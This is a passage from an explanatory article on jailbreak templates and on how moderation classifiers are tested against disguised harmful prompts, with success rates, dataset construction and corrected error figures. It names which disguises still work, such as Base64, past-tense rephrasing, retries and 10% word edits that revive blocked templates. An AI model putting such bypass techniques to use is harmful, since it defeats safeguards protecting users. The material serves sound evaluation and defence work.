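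Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions without any template, so adding AIM made the attack less effective. Chu and colleagues suggest that the developers may have trained the model to reject well-known templates whatever the question. If so, a student who pasted in AIM to ask about egg whites might get a refusal too.

The researchers also repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks for seven months in 2024. After OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a new version on February 16, every attack succeeded less often except PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. GPT-4's version stayed the same throughout, and its results changed much less.

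By August 2025, the oldest styles had become much less effective against leading models. OpenAI tested 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with some of the external safeguards relaxed. DAN and developer-mode prompts were largely ineffective, but Base64, split-up requests and altered spelling still worked occasionally. OpenAI's o3 also resisted most attacks, failing mainly on Base64-style prompts, a few rare-language translations and combined attacks. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable.

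The Claude models were most vulnerable to a much simpler change, putting the request in the past tense. For example, a student might ask how the school used to make its secret dessert. This fits none of the four categories well, because it has no invented setting, new task or claim about the rules, and it slightly changes the meaning. The exact scores from this exercise are unreliable. OpenAI found that its automatic grader had marked many careful, safe replies as failures, especially for the Claude models.

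*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the largest recent test of fixed templates. Franco put 7,826 harmful requests into each of six disguises, including Base64, a character cipher, a split-up request, a DAN role-play and an encyclopedia article, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful. The table compares the results with two attacks in which a language model writes new prompts for each request.

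| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Newly written persuasion, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search that adapts to the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco doesn't give a separate success rate for each fixed disguise, but there were 80 successes in total on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if a single disguise had produced all of them, its success rate would have been only about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the judges saw only replies that an automatic scorer had already flagged.

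The persuasion prompts included role-play and hypothetical situations, so the models were still vulnerable to pretense. They resisted familiar wording much better than new wording. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor against new persuasion prompts, but it also faced a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the gap.

Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI also replaced a fixed-prompt jailbreak test with a harder one, in which the attacker can probe, adapt and escalate over several turns. It reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

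A low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are much harder than others, but retrying clearly helps. The researchers sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an old, small model, 100 times each. Their language-model judge had found no harmful answers on a single attempt, but after 100 attempts it found at least one for half of the requests.

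An operator's system prompt, the instructions it gives a model before the conversation, can also change how well a template works. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. Giving Llama-2-7B a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. In another case, a change of personality cut the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. No personality was safe in general, because the same one had different effects on different models and attacks. All seven models were small and open, and the effect on leading models could be much weaker. But a school that tells its assistant to be cheerful or diligent should test the assistant with those instructions in place.

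When a template succeeds, a stronger model is likely to give a better answer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude models on five benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. The losses were larger on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks, so a disguise degrades the answer less when an attacker wants a known fact, such as the name of a dessert, than when they want a new recipe.

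## How are templates collected and turned into test sets?

Suppose a student posts the play about the pastry chef on a forum, and the cookery school wants to use it to test its classifier. Someone has to find the post, confirm that it is a jailbreak template, and discard any copies. They then mark the line where the request goes, insert requests, and label each wrapped prompt as safe or unsafe. Researchers make choices at every step, so two test sets built from the same posts can give the same classifier very different error rates.

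### Gathering the templates

Liu and colleagues took the simplest route, picking their 78 templates by hand from JailbreakChat alone.

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched much more widely. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and found 1,405 jailbreak prompts among them.

| Platform | Sources | All prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
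|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord (chat servers that people join by invitation) | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

JailbreakChat is one of the three websites and contributed 79 of the 1,405 prompts, or less than 6%.

Shen and colleagues identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own tags, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and accepted everything from sources devoted to jailbreaking. Because users can tag a prompt wrongly, three people then labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones. Their agreement was 0.925, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. People can therefore tell the two kinds apart consistently, although this figure doesn't measure how often the users' tags were right.

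The choice of sources matters because the places where users share prompts change. Until August 2023, most jailbreak prompts came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% came from websites. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One family of templates took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, so a collection of public posts can be months behind what attackers are using.

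*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew its collection from conversations instead of posts. It used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public logs of people talking to chatbots, and kept single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged the prompt or the response. These prompts were then sent to a model with light safety training, and only those that produced a reply the guard model Llama Guard classified as harmful were kept. This left about 16,850 prompts.

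The first filter excluded any attack that OpenAI's classifier missed in both the prompt and the response, so the collection may lack some of the prompts that are hardest for classifiers to catch.

The researchers next read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics, such as a fictional setting. GPT-4 then separated every prompt in the collection into its underlying request and the tactics around it. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

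The same procedure found only 510 distinct tactics in 666 templates from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The chat logs had 25 times as many prompts, which may explain much of the gap. Prompts in both sets used about six tactics on average.

### Removing copies and marking the slot

Popular templates circulate in many versions. If a test set contains 40 versions of DAN, a classifier that recognises DAN gets credit 40 times for one success.

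To find related versions, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other ("cake" and "bake" are one change apart). They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5 and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. The 1,405 prompts formed 131 groups, only 11 of which had nine or more members. Prompts in these larger groups circulated for an average of 208 days, compared with 42 days for the rest.

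The main test used 55 templates, five from each of the 11 large groups: the earliest prompt, the latest, the one closest to the others and two chosen at random. Prompts from outside these groups were tested separately.

Comparing characters can miss a template that somebody has completely reworded. *WildTeaming at Scale* instead compared the meanings of GPT-4's definitions of the tactics. It didn't use the names, because GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to the same tactic.

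The slot for the request is easy to mark in JailbreakChat templates, which usually come with a placeholder in capital letters. In the chat logs, users had already written their requests into the text, so GPT-4 had to extract them.

*WildJailbreak*, the dataset built from the chat logs, contains newly written prompts rather than reusable templates. A language model, either Mixtral or GPT-4, wrote each disguised prompt from a plain request and two to seven tactics chosen at random from those found in the logs. Two filters then removed prompts that had drifted off the subject or become too harmless. The dataset tests whether a classifier can handle new wording, but it can't show how well the classifier detects a particular template from a forum.

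### Inserting the requests

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's policy restricted, and checked them by hand. Putting each of these 390 questions into each of 55 templates gives 21,450 wrapped prompts. The researchers report a test set of 107,250 samples because they sent each prompt five times. Repeating prompts adds little when testing a classifier that always labels the same text the same way.

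Other researchers can reuse a template by putting a different request in the slot. In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used templates from JailbreakChat to test whether models would reproduce copyrighted books. Of the 78 templates, they dropped two that needed several rounds of conversation and filled the slot in the other 76 with a request for the text of a book. They also replaced "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" with the names of the model under test and its developer, such as "Claude" and "Anthropic".

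Many public templates need this kind of editing because people wrote them for one product. On FlowGPT, the largest source in the collection by Shen and colleagues, about 90% of the jailbreak prompts targeted GPT-3.5.

Most of the 76 templates were ineffective, and which ones worked varied by model. On copyrighted books, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 18% of plain requests and 81.4% of those wrapped in a template, so the templates made it more cautious on average. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases and counted an offer to summarise the book as a refusal. Even so, the result suggests that a template that once worked may not be a hard test after someone changes the request and the names.

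### Three ways to build a test set

The three sets below divide their variety differently between requests and disguises.

| | BeaverTails-adv | BELLS-O jailbreak set | BET set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Questions from BeaverTails, all harmful | 620 harmful, 100 harmless | 10 harmful, 1 harmless |
| Disguises | Internet templates from all four categories | 13 techniques in nine treatments | 843 combinations of 148 building blocks |
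| Size | 110,822 question-and-answer pairs | 6,406 prompts | 9,069 prompts |

**BeaverTails-adv.** Wu and colleagues started from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm. In their version, every question is harmful but some of the answers are safe, so the set is suitable for testing output moderation. They put the questions into the templates and set aside 22,165 of the resulting pairs for testing.

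The description of BeaverTails-adv includes changes only to the questions, so the answers apparently still respond to the plain versions, whereas a host model that accepted the play about the pastry chef would probably reply with a line of dialogue. A classifier's score on BeaverTails-adv may therefore be weak evidence of how well it handles disguised answers.

For combined moderation, Wu and colleagues mixed these pairs with an equal number of ordinary instruction-answer pairs from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and labelled the ordinary pairs safe.

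For the BELLS-O jailbreak set, Waibl and colleagues needed short, direct requests that a program could wrap in templates automatically. They left out prompts borrowed from other datasets, because these were often wordy or indirect, and hate speech, because it was mostly statements. This left 720 requests. According to their quotas, people wrote 270 of the 620 harmful ones and a language model wrote the other 350.

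Each request then went through nine treatments:

- Six are forms of obfuscation, such as encodings and rare languages.
- Two place the request among harmless questions and answers, on subjects such as gardening.
- One covers all five psychological techniques, including role-play.

Nine treatments of 720 requests would give 6,480 prompts, but 74 translations failed the quality check, which leaves 6,406.

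The psychological techniques are expensive to produce, so they share one treatment and make up only 720 prompts, or 11% of the BELLS-O set. Obfuscation makes up 66%. On JailbreakChat, by contrast, 76 of the 78 templates involved pretending. A classifier's overall score on BELLS-O mostly reflects how well it handles altered text, so an operator worried about role-play should look at the score for the psychological treatment alone.

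Waibl and colleagues built a second set, the BET set, with PRISM Eval's Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET). Of the tool's 148 building blocks, 73 change the instructions around a request, for example by adding a fictional world, and 75 change the request itself, for example by putting it in the past tense. The tool applies the blocks singly, in pairs and in larger random combinations.

The researchers applied 843 combinations to 11 requests, one for each of ten kinds of harm and one harmless request. That would give 9,273 prompts, but some combinations failed for some requests, leaving 9,069. The 843 combinations are a small sample, since 148 blocks can form 10,878 pairs.

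BET is good at showing which disguises cause classifiers to make mistakes, but it provides much less information about which requests do. A classifier that classifies one of the ten harmful requests as harmless could lose about a tenth of its score, however well it handles disguises.

### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Unless a test also disguises harmless requests, a classifier can score well just by flagging every template.

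Wu and colleagues' combined set probably has this problem. They describe adding the Alpaca-GPT4 instructions but don't mention wrapping them in templates. Their false positive rates also suggest that the instructions were left unwrapped. For three of the five host models, the rate is identical across all four template categories (0.471% for ChatGLM3, for example). If the harmless instructions had also been inside templates, the rate would probably have varied with the template.

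A classifier can't use this shortcut on BeaverTails-adv alone. Every question in it is in a template, whether the answer is safe or unsafe, so the presence of a template doesn't help predict the correct label.

*WildTeaming at Scale* shows how misleading a test without disguised harmless requests can be. WildJailbreak has four kinds of training example, with 261,534 in total:

| | Plain | Disguised |
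|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

The researchers trained one small chat model on a sample of all four kinds and another on the harmful kinds alone, then tested both on disguised prompts they had held back from training. The model trained only on harmful examples gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 1.7% for the other model. But it also refused 54.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.6%. A moderation classifier trained only on harmful examples could similarly learn to wrongly flag harmless disguised prompts, though the experiment tested only chat models.

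The number of different harmless requests also matters. The BELLS-O jailbreak set has 100, each in up to nine disguises. All of BET's harmless prompts contain the same sentence, so Waibl and colleagues warn that their margins of error for false positives on jailbreaks are too narrow.

Researchers also have to decide what the label describes. Waibl and colleagues label the request, whereas Shen and colleagues label the template, so a prompt in their collection counts as a jailbreak whatever the user later asks. Either rule is reasonable, but they can conflict when researchers borrow data, as Waibl and colleagues do when they use Shen and colleagues' collection as one of their four jailbreak tests. The DAN prompt most typical of its group in that collection sets up a character and tells the model how to answer later questions. A classifier that looks strictly for a harmful request could reasonably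 let this prompt through, and the test would count that as a miss.

### Familiar templates and old templates

A classifier may do well on a template because it can detect the request behind the disguise, or because its training data contained the same text. Only the former helps with templates it wasn't trained on.

*WildTeaming at Scale* gives an example, again with a chat model. The researchers added public safety data to the model's training, including data from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to two sets of disguised requests, and how often it did so when trained on WildJailbreak instead.

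| Safety training | Templates from Shen and colleagues | WildJailbreak test prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Public data, including the collection by Shen and colleagues | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Training on the public data removed more than half of the problem in the first column but barely helped against the other disguises in the second. Training on WildJailbreak carried over to other disguises much better, but the model was still far stronger on WildJailbreak's own test prompts. Those prompts were new to the model, but they were produced by the same method as the training prompts. Testing on held-out prompts from the same dataset is therefore a weaker check than testing on a different dataset.

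Wu and colleagues say that their classifier never saw the test templates during training, but they also list a training portion of BeaverTails-adv and say that they trained on each dataset's training portion. These statements can both be true if the training and test portions use different templates, or if the classifier in that test was trained on other data. The classifier had still seen some of these kinds of disguise, because they had a language model rewrite 20% of the harmful training prompts as jailbreaks, with instructions that named patterns such as character role play.

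Templates can also become less effective as they age, since developers can study them once they are public. Of the 55 templates Shen and colleagues chose, 37 succeeded more than 80% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but 39 succeeded less than 10% of the time on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT.

Small edits undid much of this protection. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective templates raised their success rate on the new version from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI had apparently blocked particular wordings more than the underlying trick. A test that uses old templates word for word can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. Results on the 2022 and 2023 templates in the BELLS-O comparison call for caution because classifier developers have had about three years to study those templates.

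### Traces of the model that wrote the test

Language models write many test prompts because having people write them is slow and expensive. But each model's writing has stylistic patterns, and a classifier built on a related model may pick up on them.

In Waibl and colleagues' first run on undisguised prompts, a small Mistral model called Ministral 3B detected about 97% of the harmful ones and outperformed the other models by a wide margin. Because a modified Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, the researchers suspected that Ministral was responding to a statistical trace of that model's writing.

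To remove the trace, they had a model from another family paraphrase the 380 machine-written harmful prompts. They had trained this model on human texts paired with Mistral's paraphrases of them, so that it learned to turn Mistral's style back into something more human. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. If paraphrasing had simply made the prompts harder, the other scores should have fallen too.

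The researchers had changed only about a third of the harmful prompts, so a drop of three percentage points is larger than it may sound. If that run used all 1,100 harmful prompts in the final set, the drop amounts to about 33 prompts, or nearly 9% of the 380 that were changed.

The repair also affects the jailbreak set, which takes its machine-written requests from the same source. The repair may be incomplete, since the researchers checked it by looking at scores and had no independent way to detect the trace. The paraphrasing also didn't cover the role-play scenarios, which a version of GLM-4.7-Flash wrote later. This omission is less worrying because none of the 33 systems compared is a GLM model.

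WildJailbreak could favor some of the classifiers tested on it. Mistral's Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-4 generated its disguised prompts, and Waibl and colleagues used it to compare classifiers that include several Mistral and OpenAI models. If those models have an advantage on prompts in a familiar style, their scores on this set would be higher, so a narrow lead there is weak evidence that one of them is better at detecting jailbreaks.

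## How much did classifiers lose when all four categories were tested?

In the original test of all four categories, Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of moderation classifiers on question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, then put the questions into templates and measured it again. They reported that accuracy fell by 2 to 17 percentage points, but some of their figures contradict each other. For BeaverDam-7B, one of the best classifiers in the test, they reported a loss of 16 points, but its error rates imply a loss of about 9.

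The classifiers are also old. The paper came out in October 2024 and tested Llama Guard 2, which Meta has followed with Llama Guard 3 and 4.

### A new question with the same answer

The main test covered output moderation, in which the classifiers judged whether each answer was safe. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting several answers to each question and paying annotators to label every question-answer pair. In an early release of about 30,000 pairs, questions averaged 14 words and answers 61.

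Wu and colleagues apparently kept these answers word for word when they put the questions into templates, and the test set has the same number of pairs before and after.

The correct label should almost always stay the same too. If a classifier changes its verdict, rewording the question has affected how it judges an unchanged answer. A classifier that read only the answer would give the same verdict both times.

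The template also reduces the answer's share of the text. The answer makes up about four-fifths of the words in a plain pair, but a 500-word template would cut this to about a tenth.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, ran a cleaner test of the same effect on newer classifiers. They placed Wikipedia passages next to harmful questions, as a chat service does when it looks up documents before answering. They then ran five classifiers, including Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, on about 54,000 answers with and without the passages.

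The verdict changed in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the classifier, and in 8.4% on average. The researchers checked 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. The other 36% had gone from wrong to right, so the net loss of accuracy was only about 2 points:

8.4% × (0.64 − 0.36) ≈ 2.4%

A small fall in accuracy can therefore hide a much larger number of changed verdicts. Adding more passages made little difference, because one was enough to cause most of the changes.

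Keeping the answer fixed isolates the effect of the question, but it makes the test less realistic, because a disguised question would often get a disguised answer. BeaverTails also has answers from only one model, and a classifier's score can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Llama Guard classified ten models' responses to jailbreak prompts. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harm caught, ranged from 44.4% to 74.6% across those models.

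### The published losses

Legilimens, the classifier that Wu and colleagues built, is a probe. In this test its host model was Llama 2. They compared it with several existing systems:

- BeaverDam-7B is a guard model trained on BeaverTails itself.
- Llama Guard 2 is a guard model from Meta.
- GradSafe uses gradients, which describe how training on a text would change a model's parameters, to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.
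- GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo served as general-purpose judges.
- OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API are commercial services for detecting harmful or abusive text.

The table leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose figures appear below. In each cell, the first number is for plain questions and the second is for wrapped ones.

| Classifier | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
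|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverDam-7B | 89.50% → 73.75% | 8.1% → 27.0% | 4.8% → 2.9% |
| Legilimens | 88.11% → 84.49% | 11.4% → 14.8% | 12.0% → 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 83.00% → 75.00% | 67.3% → 82.1% | 17.6% → 15.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.38% → 75.70% | 36.1% → 40.6% | 6.1% → 5.4% |
| GradSafe | 73.80% → 57.10% | 28.7% → 57.3% | 23.3% → 26.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 51.70% → 47.95% | 81.0% → 80.4% | 6.8% → 17.2% |
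| Perspective API | 47.72% → 45.95% | 90.7% → 99.6% | 6.4% → 1.2% |

With the templates applied, BeaverDam-7B missed more than three times as many unsafe answers but raised fewer false alarms, so it became more likely to call any answer safe. GradSafe missed twice as many unsafe answers and also raised slightly more false alarms, so it became worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. OpenAI's service missed about as many unsafe answers as before, but its false alarm rate more than doubled.

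Perspective's small fall in accuracy is misleading. It had little accuracy to lose, and on wrapped questions it flagged almost nothing.

Some of the errors on plain questions come from differences in moderation policy. BeaverTails labels the question and answer together, so a harmful question followed by a good refusal counts as safe. Many other policies treat the harmful question as a violation in itself. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes most of the label disagreements in its BeaverTails sample to such differences.

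The labels are also uncertain. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by having annotators vote, but some borderline cases must remain. Undisguised BeaverTails answers are still hard for recent guard models. The base model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, has an F1 score of 72.3% on them. The change in score between plain and wrapped questions is therefore more informative than either score alone, because the same policy differences affect both.

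### Accuracy figures that don't fit the error rates

A classifier's accuracy follows from its two error rates and the mix of items. If u is the share of items that are unsafe, then

accuracy = 1 − [u × FNR + (1 − u) × FPR]

The overall error must therefore lie between the false negative rate and the false positive rate, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe items. On plain questions, two models' published accuracies imply errors outside that range. BeaverDam-7B's error would be 10.5%, higher than both of its rates (8.1% and 4.8%), and GPT-4's would be 17.0%, lower than both of its rates (67.3% and 17.6%).

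The error rates are probably the more reliable figures. Wu and colleagues give them to three decimal places, precisely enough to recover the underlying counts. On wrapped questions, the rates of all the existing systems except GPT-4 fit a sample of 2,000 pairs, 1,074 unsafe and 926 safe. For example, BeaverDam-7B's rates of 27.002% and 2.916% are 290 of 1,074 and 27 of 926. The sample's unsafe share, 53.7%, is close to the 55.36% that Ji and colleagues report for their full dataset. The counts also exactly reproduce the published accuracy of GradSafe and Llama Guard 2.

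GPT-4's rates fit a sample of only 100 pairs. The table shows the accuracy calculated from these counts for the three classifiers whose published figures are clearly inconsistent.

| Classifier | Apparent sample | Plain | Wrapped | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BeaverDam-7B | 2,000 | 93.5% | 84.2% | −9.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,000 | 55.4% | 47.6% | −7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 58% | 47% | −11 |

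The correction changes the ranking. Wu and colleagues report that Legilimens did best on wrapped questions, almost 11 points ahead of BeaverDam-7B. With the recalculated figure, the two are nearly tied at 84.5% and 84.2%. BeaverDam-7B still lost more accuracy than Legilimens, but it started from a higher level.

Legilimens may also have had an advantage, since its training data for this test apparently included other wrapped questions. Nothing suggests that the existing systems had the same preparation. The smaller loss could therefore come from practice on templates and not from reading activations. (Its loss is slightly uncertain too, because another table in the paper gives 87.28% instead of 88.11% for what seems to be the same setup on plain questions.)

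The sample sizes make some of the other differences uncertain. GPT-4 apparently missed 33 of 49 unsafe answers on plain questions and 46 of 56 on wrapped ones. Its miss rate rose by 15 points, but the margin of error is about 17, so chance alone could explain the rise. Llama Guard 2 lost 1.7 points, but its wrapped score alone has a margin of error of about 2 points.

GradSafe's two samples did not contain the same pairs, since the plain one had 1,089 unsafe pairs and the wrapped one had 1,074. But its false negative rate doubled, which is far too large a change for sampling to explain.

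### A combined test with an easy shortcut

Wu and colleagues also tested combined moderation, and their results by category come from this test. Half of the items are BeaverTails pairs labelled unsafe, and the other half are ordinary Alpaca-GPT4 pairs labelled safe. They seem to have put only the BeaverTails pairs into templates, so a classifier could get a perfect score on the wrapped version of the test by flagging every item in a template.

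GradSafe's results are consistent with such a shortcut. In the output test, where safe and unsafe pairs both had templates, wrapping doubled the share of unsafe items GradSafe missed. In the combined test, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.9% after wrapping. It missed 44.5% of harmful items instead of 47.1%, and raised no false alarms in either version. Templates may have made the harmful half easier for GradSafe to identify.

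Legilimens scored 99.56% on the plain version and 97.34% on the wrapped one. The plain score suggests that the test is easy even without templates. The two halves come from different datasets with different subjects and styles, so a classifier trained on both can learn to tell the datasets apart.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Wu and colleagues treat every BeaverTails question as unsafe, but Ji and colleagues told their annotators that a question can be safe. In one of their examples, the question asks for four-letter slang words and the answer lists abbreviations such as "brb". A classifier that sensibly allowed this pair would be marked wrong in the combined test.

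The test is particularly unfair to the two general-purpose judges, because their instructions covered only sexuality, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. BeaverTails also covers theft, privacy, drugs and several other subjects, so a judge that followed its instructions would let many harmful questions through. Even on the plain version, GPT-4 missed 68.9% of the harmful items and GPT-3.5-Turbo missed 83.4%. In the output test, by contrast, the instructions listed all 14 kinds of harm.

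GPT-3.5-Turbo's false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 22.4% in the wrapped version, although the test's description implies that the harmless half should have been the same. No other classifier's rate rose by more than about 5.5 points. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Perhaps the service changed between runs, or GPT-3.5-Turbo received different items.

### Results for each category

Legilimens is the only classifier with published results for these four categories. Other researchers divide attacks differently. Waibl and colleagues report results for their own nine treatments, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses 12 attack categories.

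Wu and colleagues built Legilimens on five host models, each with 6 to 7 billion parameters. For each category, they used about 11,000 harmful items in templates and 10,400 plain harmless ones. The table gives the false negative rates.

| Category | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | Falcon | Dolly | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretending | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Attention shifting | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 16.9% |
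| Privilege escalation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Syntactic transformation | 15.3% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 29.1% | 22.4% |

Syntactic transformation was the hardest category on every host. On Llama 2, Legilimens missed one attention-shifting item but about 1,470 syntactic ones. The host model also made a large difference. Legilimens missed almost six times as many syntactic items on Dolly as on Falcon.

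Other tests have found similar weaknesses. *DecipherGuard* (2025) introduces a classifier and compares it with older ones, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API, on ten jailbreak attacks. The new classifier did substantially better than both on attacks that obscure the text of a prompt.

On four of the hosts, Legilimens missed less than 4% of the items in each of the other three categories, which supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that these categories have little effect on it. On Vicuna, however, it missed about one in six attention-shifting items and one in ten privilege-escalation items. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 with the same architecture and further training on conversations, so a probe that works well on one model may need retesting after someone trains that model further.

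The very low error rates on the other hosts are weak evidence that Legilimens can judge what is inside a template, because apparently only the harmful items had templates. In a role-play, for example, it may have detected the harmful request or just the role-play itself. The syntactic results are more informative, because Legilimens missed many items even though recognizing the template would have been enough to flag them.

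The accuracy figures for each category are again inconsistent with the error rates. The table compares the published false negative rates with those implied by the published accuracy, assuming the false positive rates are correct.

| Host and category | Published rate | Rate implied by accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vicuna, attention shifting | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Vicuna, privilege escalation | 10.0% | 3.5% |
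| Dolly, privilege escalation | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2, syntactic transformation | 13.3% | 19.8% |
| ChatGLM3, syntactic transformation | 15.3% | 12.6% |

Both sets of figures show that attention shifting was a serious problem on Vicuna and that syntactic transformation was the hardest category on every host. They differ on whether privilege escalation caused more trouble on Vicuna or Dolly. The published figures could come from different training runs, though the paper doesn't say so.

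### Misses that a lower threshold could catch

Some of the missed items were probably close to the threshold. Besides accuracy, Wu and colleagues report the *AUC*, which is the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 1 means some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For attention shifting on Vicuna, Legilimens had an AUC of 0.9961, even though it missed 16.9% of the harmful items. The templates had lowered the scores of many harmful items below the threshold, but most of these scores were still higher than those of harmless items. A lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful items.

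The AUC sets a limit on how many items the classifier would still miss. If an operator accepts a false positive rate of x, then

FNR ≤ (1 − AUC) / x

At a false positive rate of 5%, Legilimens would miss at most 0.0039 / 0.05 = 7.8% of attention-shifting items on Vicuna and 5.8% of syntactic transformation items on Llama 2. On Dolly, the AUC for syntactic transformation was 0.9776, which gives a limit of 45%, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement there.

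A false positive rate of 5% would be far too high for most services, where nearly all prompts are harmless. The true rate could be even higher, because the AUC compares harmful items in templates with harmless ones outside them. If students at the cookery school also use role-play for innocent questions, a lower threshold might flag many of those, and this test doesn't measure how many.

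## How do newer moderation systems handle disguised prompts?

The best newer systems still catch most disguised harmful prompts, but they wrongly flag harmless prompts much more often when those are disguised. The broadest evidence comes from BELLS-O (Waibl et al.), which compared 33 systems from 17 developers.

### From plain prompts to disguised ones

On plain prompts, the top systems flagged 93% to 95% of the harmful requests. Two general-purpose judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the small Ministral 3B, did not differ significantly from the leading guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 70.4%, and Google's small ShieldGemma-2B flagged only 18.3%.

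Waibl and colleagues ran the jailbreak tests on only 19 of the 33 systems: 14 general-purpose judges and five *dedicated detectors*, built specifically to detect jailbreaks or injected instructions. They did not run these tests on guard models such as Qwen3Guard, so their results can't show how much worse a leading guard model performs when an attacker disguises the request.

The table below covers the ten systems tested on both plain prompts and the BELLS-O jailbreak set. In each cell, the first number is for plain prompts and the second is for disguised ones.

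| System | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% → 83.4% | 0.3% → 7.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% → 74.8% | 1.7% → 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% → 84.5% | 0.9% → 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% → 65.4% | 0.1% → 7.6% |
| Lakera Guard (dedicated detector) | 89.6% → 85.7% | 20.3% → 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% → 84.4% | 0.3% → 7.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.5% → 83.8% | 0.5% → 10.6% |
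| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% → 75.8% | 0.0% → 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 62.7% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.9% → 70.0% | 0.2% → 6.1% |

A system's score on plain prompts is a poor predictor of its score on disguised ones. Mistral Large 3 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on plain prompts, but on disguised prompts Mistral Large 3's score fell by 25 points and GPT-5.2's by 5. All ten systems flagged more harmless prompts when those prompts were disguised.

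The changes are approximate because the two tests use partly different requests. The plain test includes hate speech, which many judges missed, but the jailbreak set does not. Without hate speech, GPT-5.2 would have flagged about 92% of the plain harmful prompts, so the disguises probably reduced the share it flagged by closer to 8 points. The result for gpt-oss-20b is especially uncertain because it gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the plain prompts, and Waibl and colleagues left those out.

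### False alarms on disguised harmless requests

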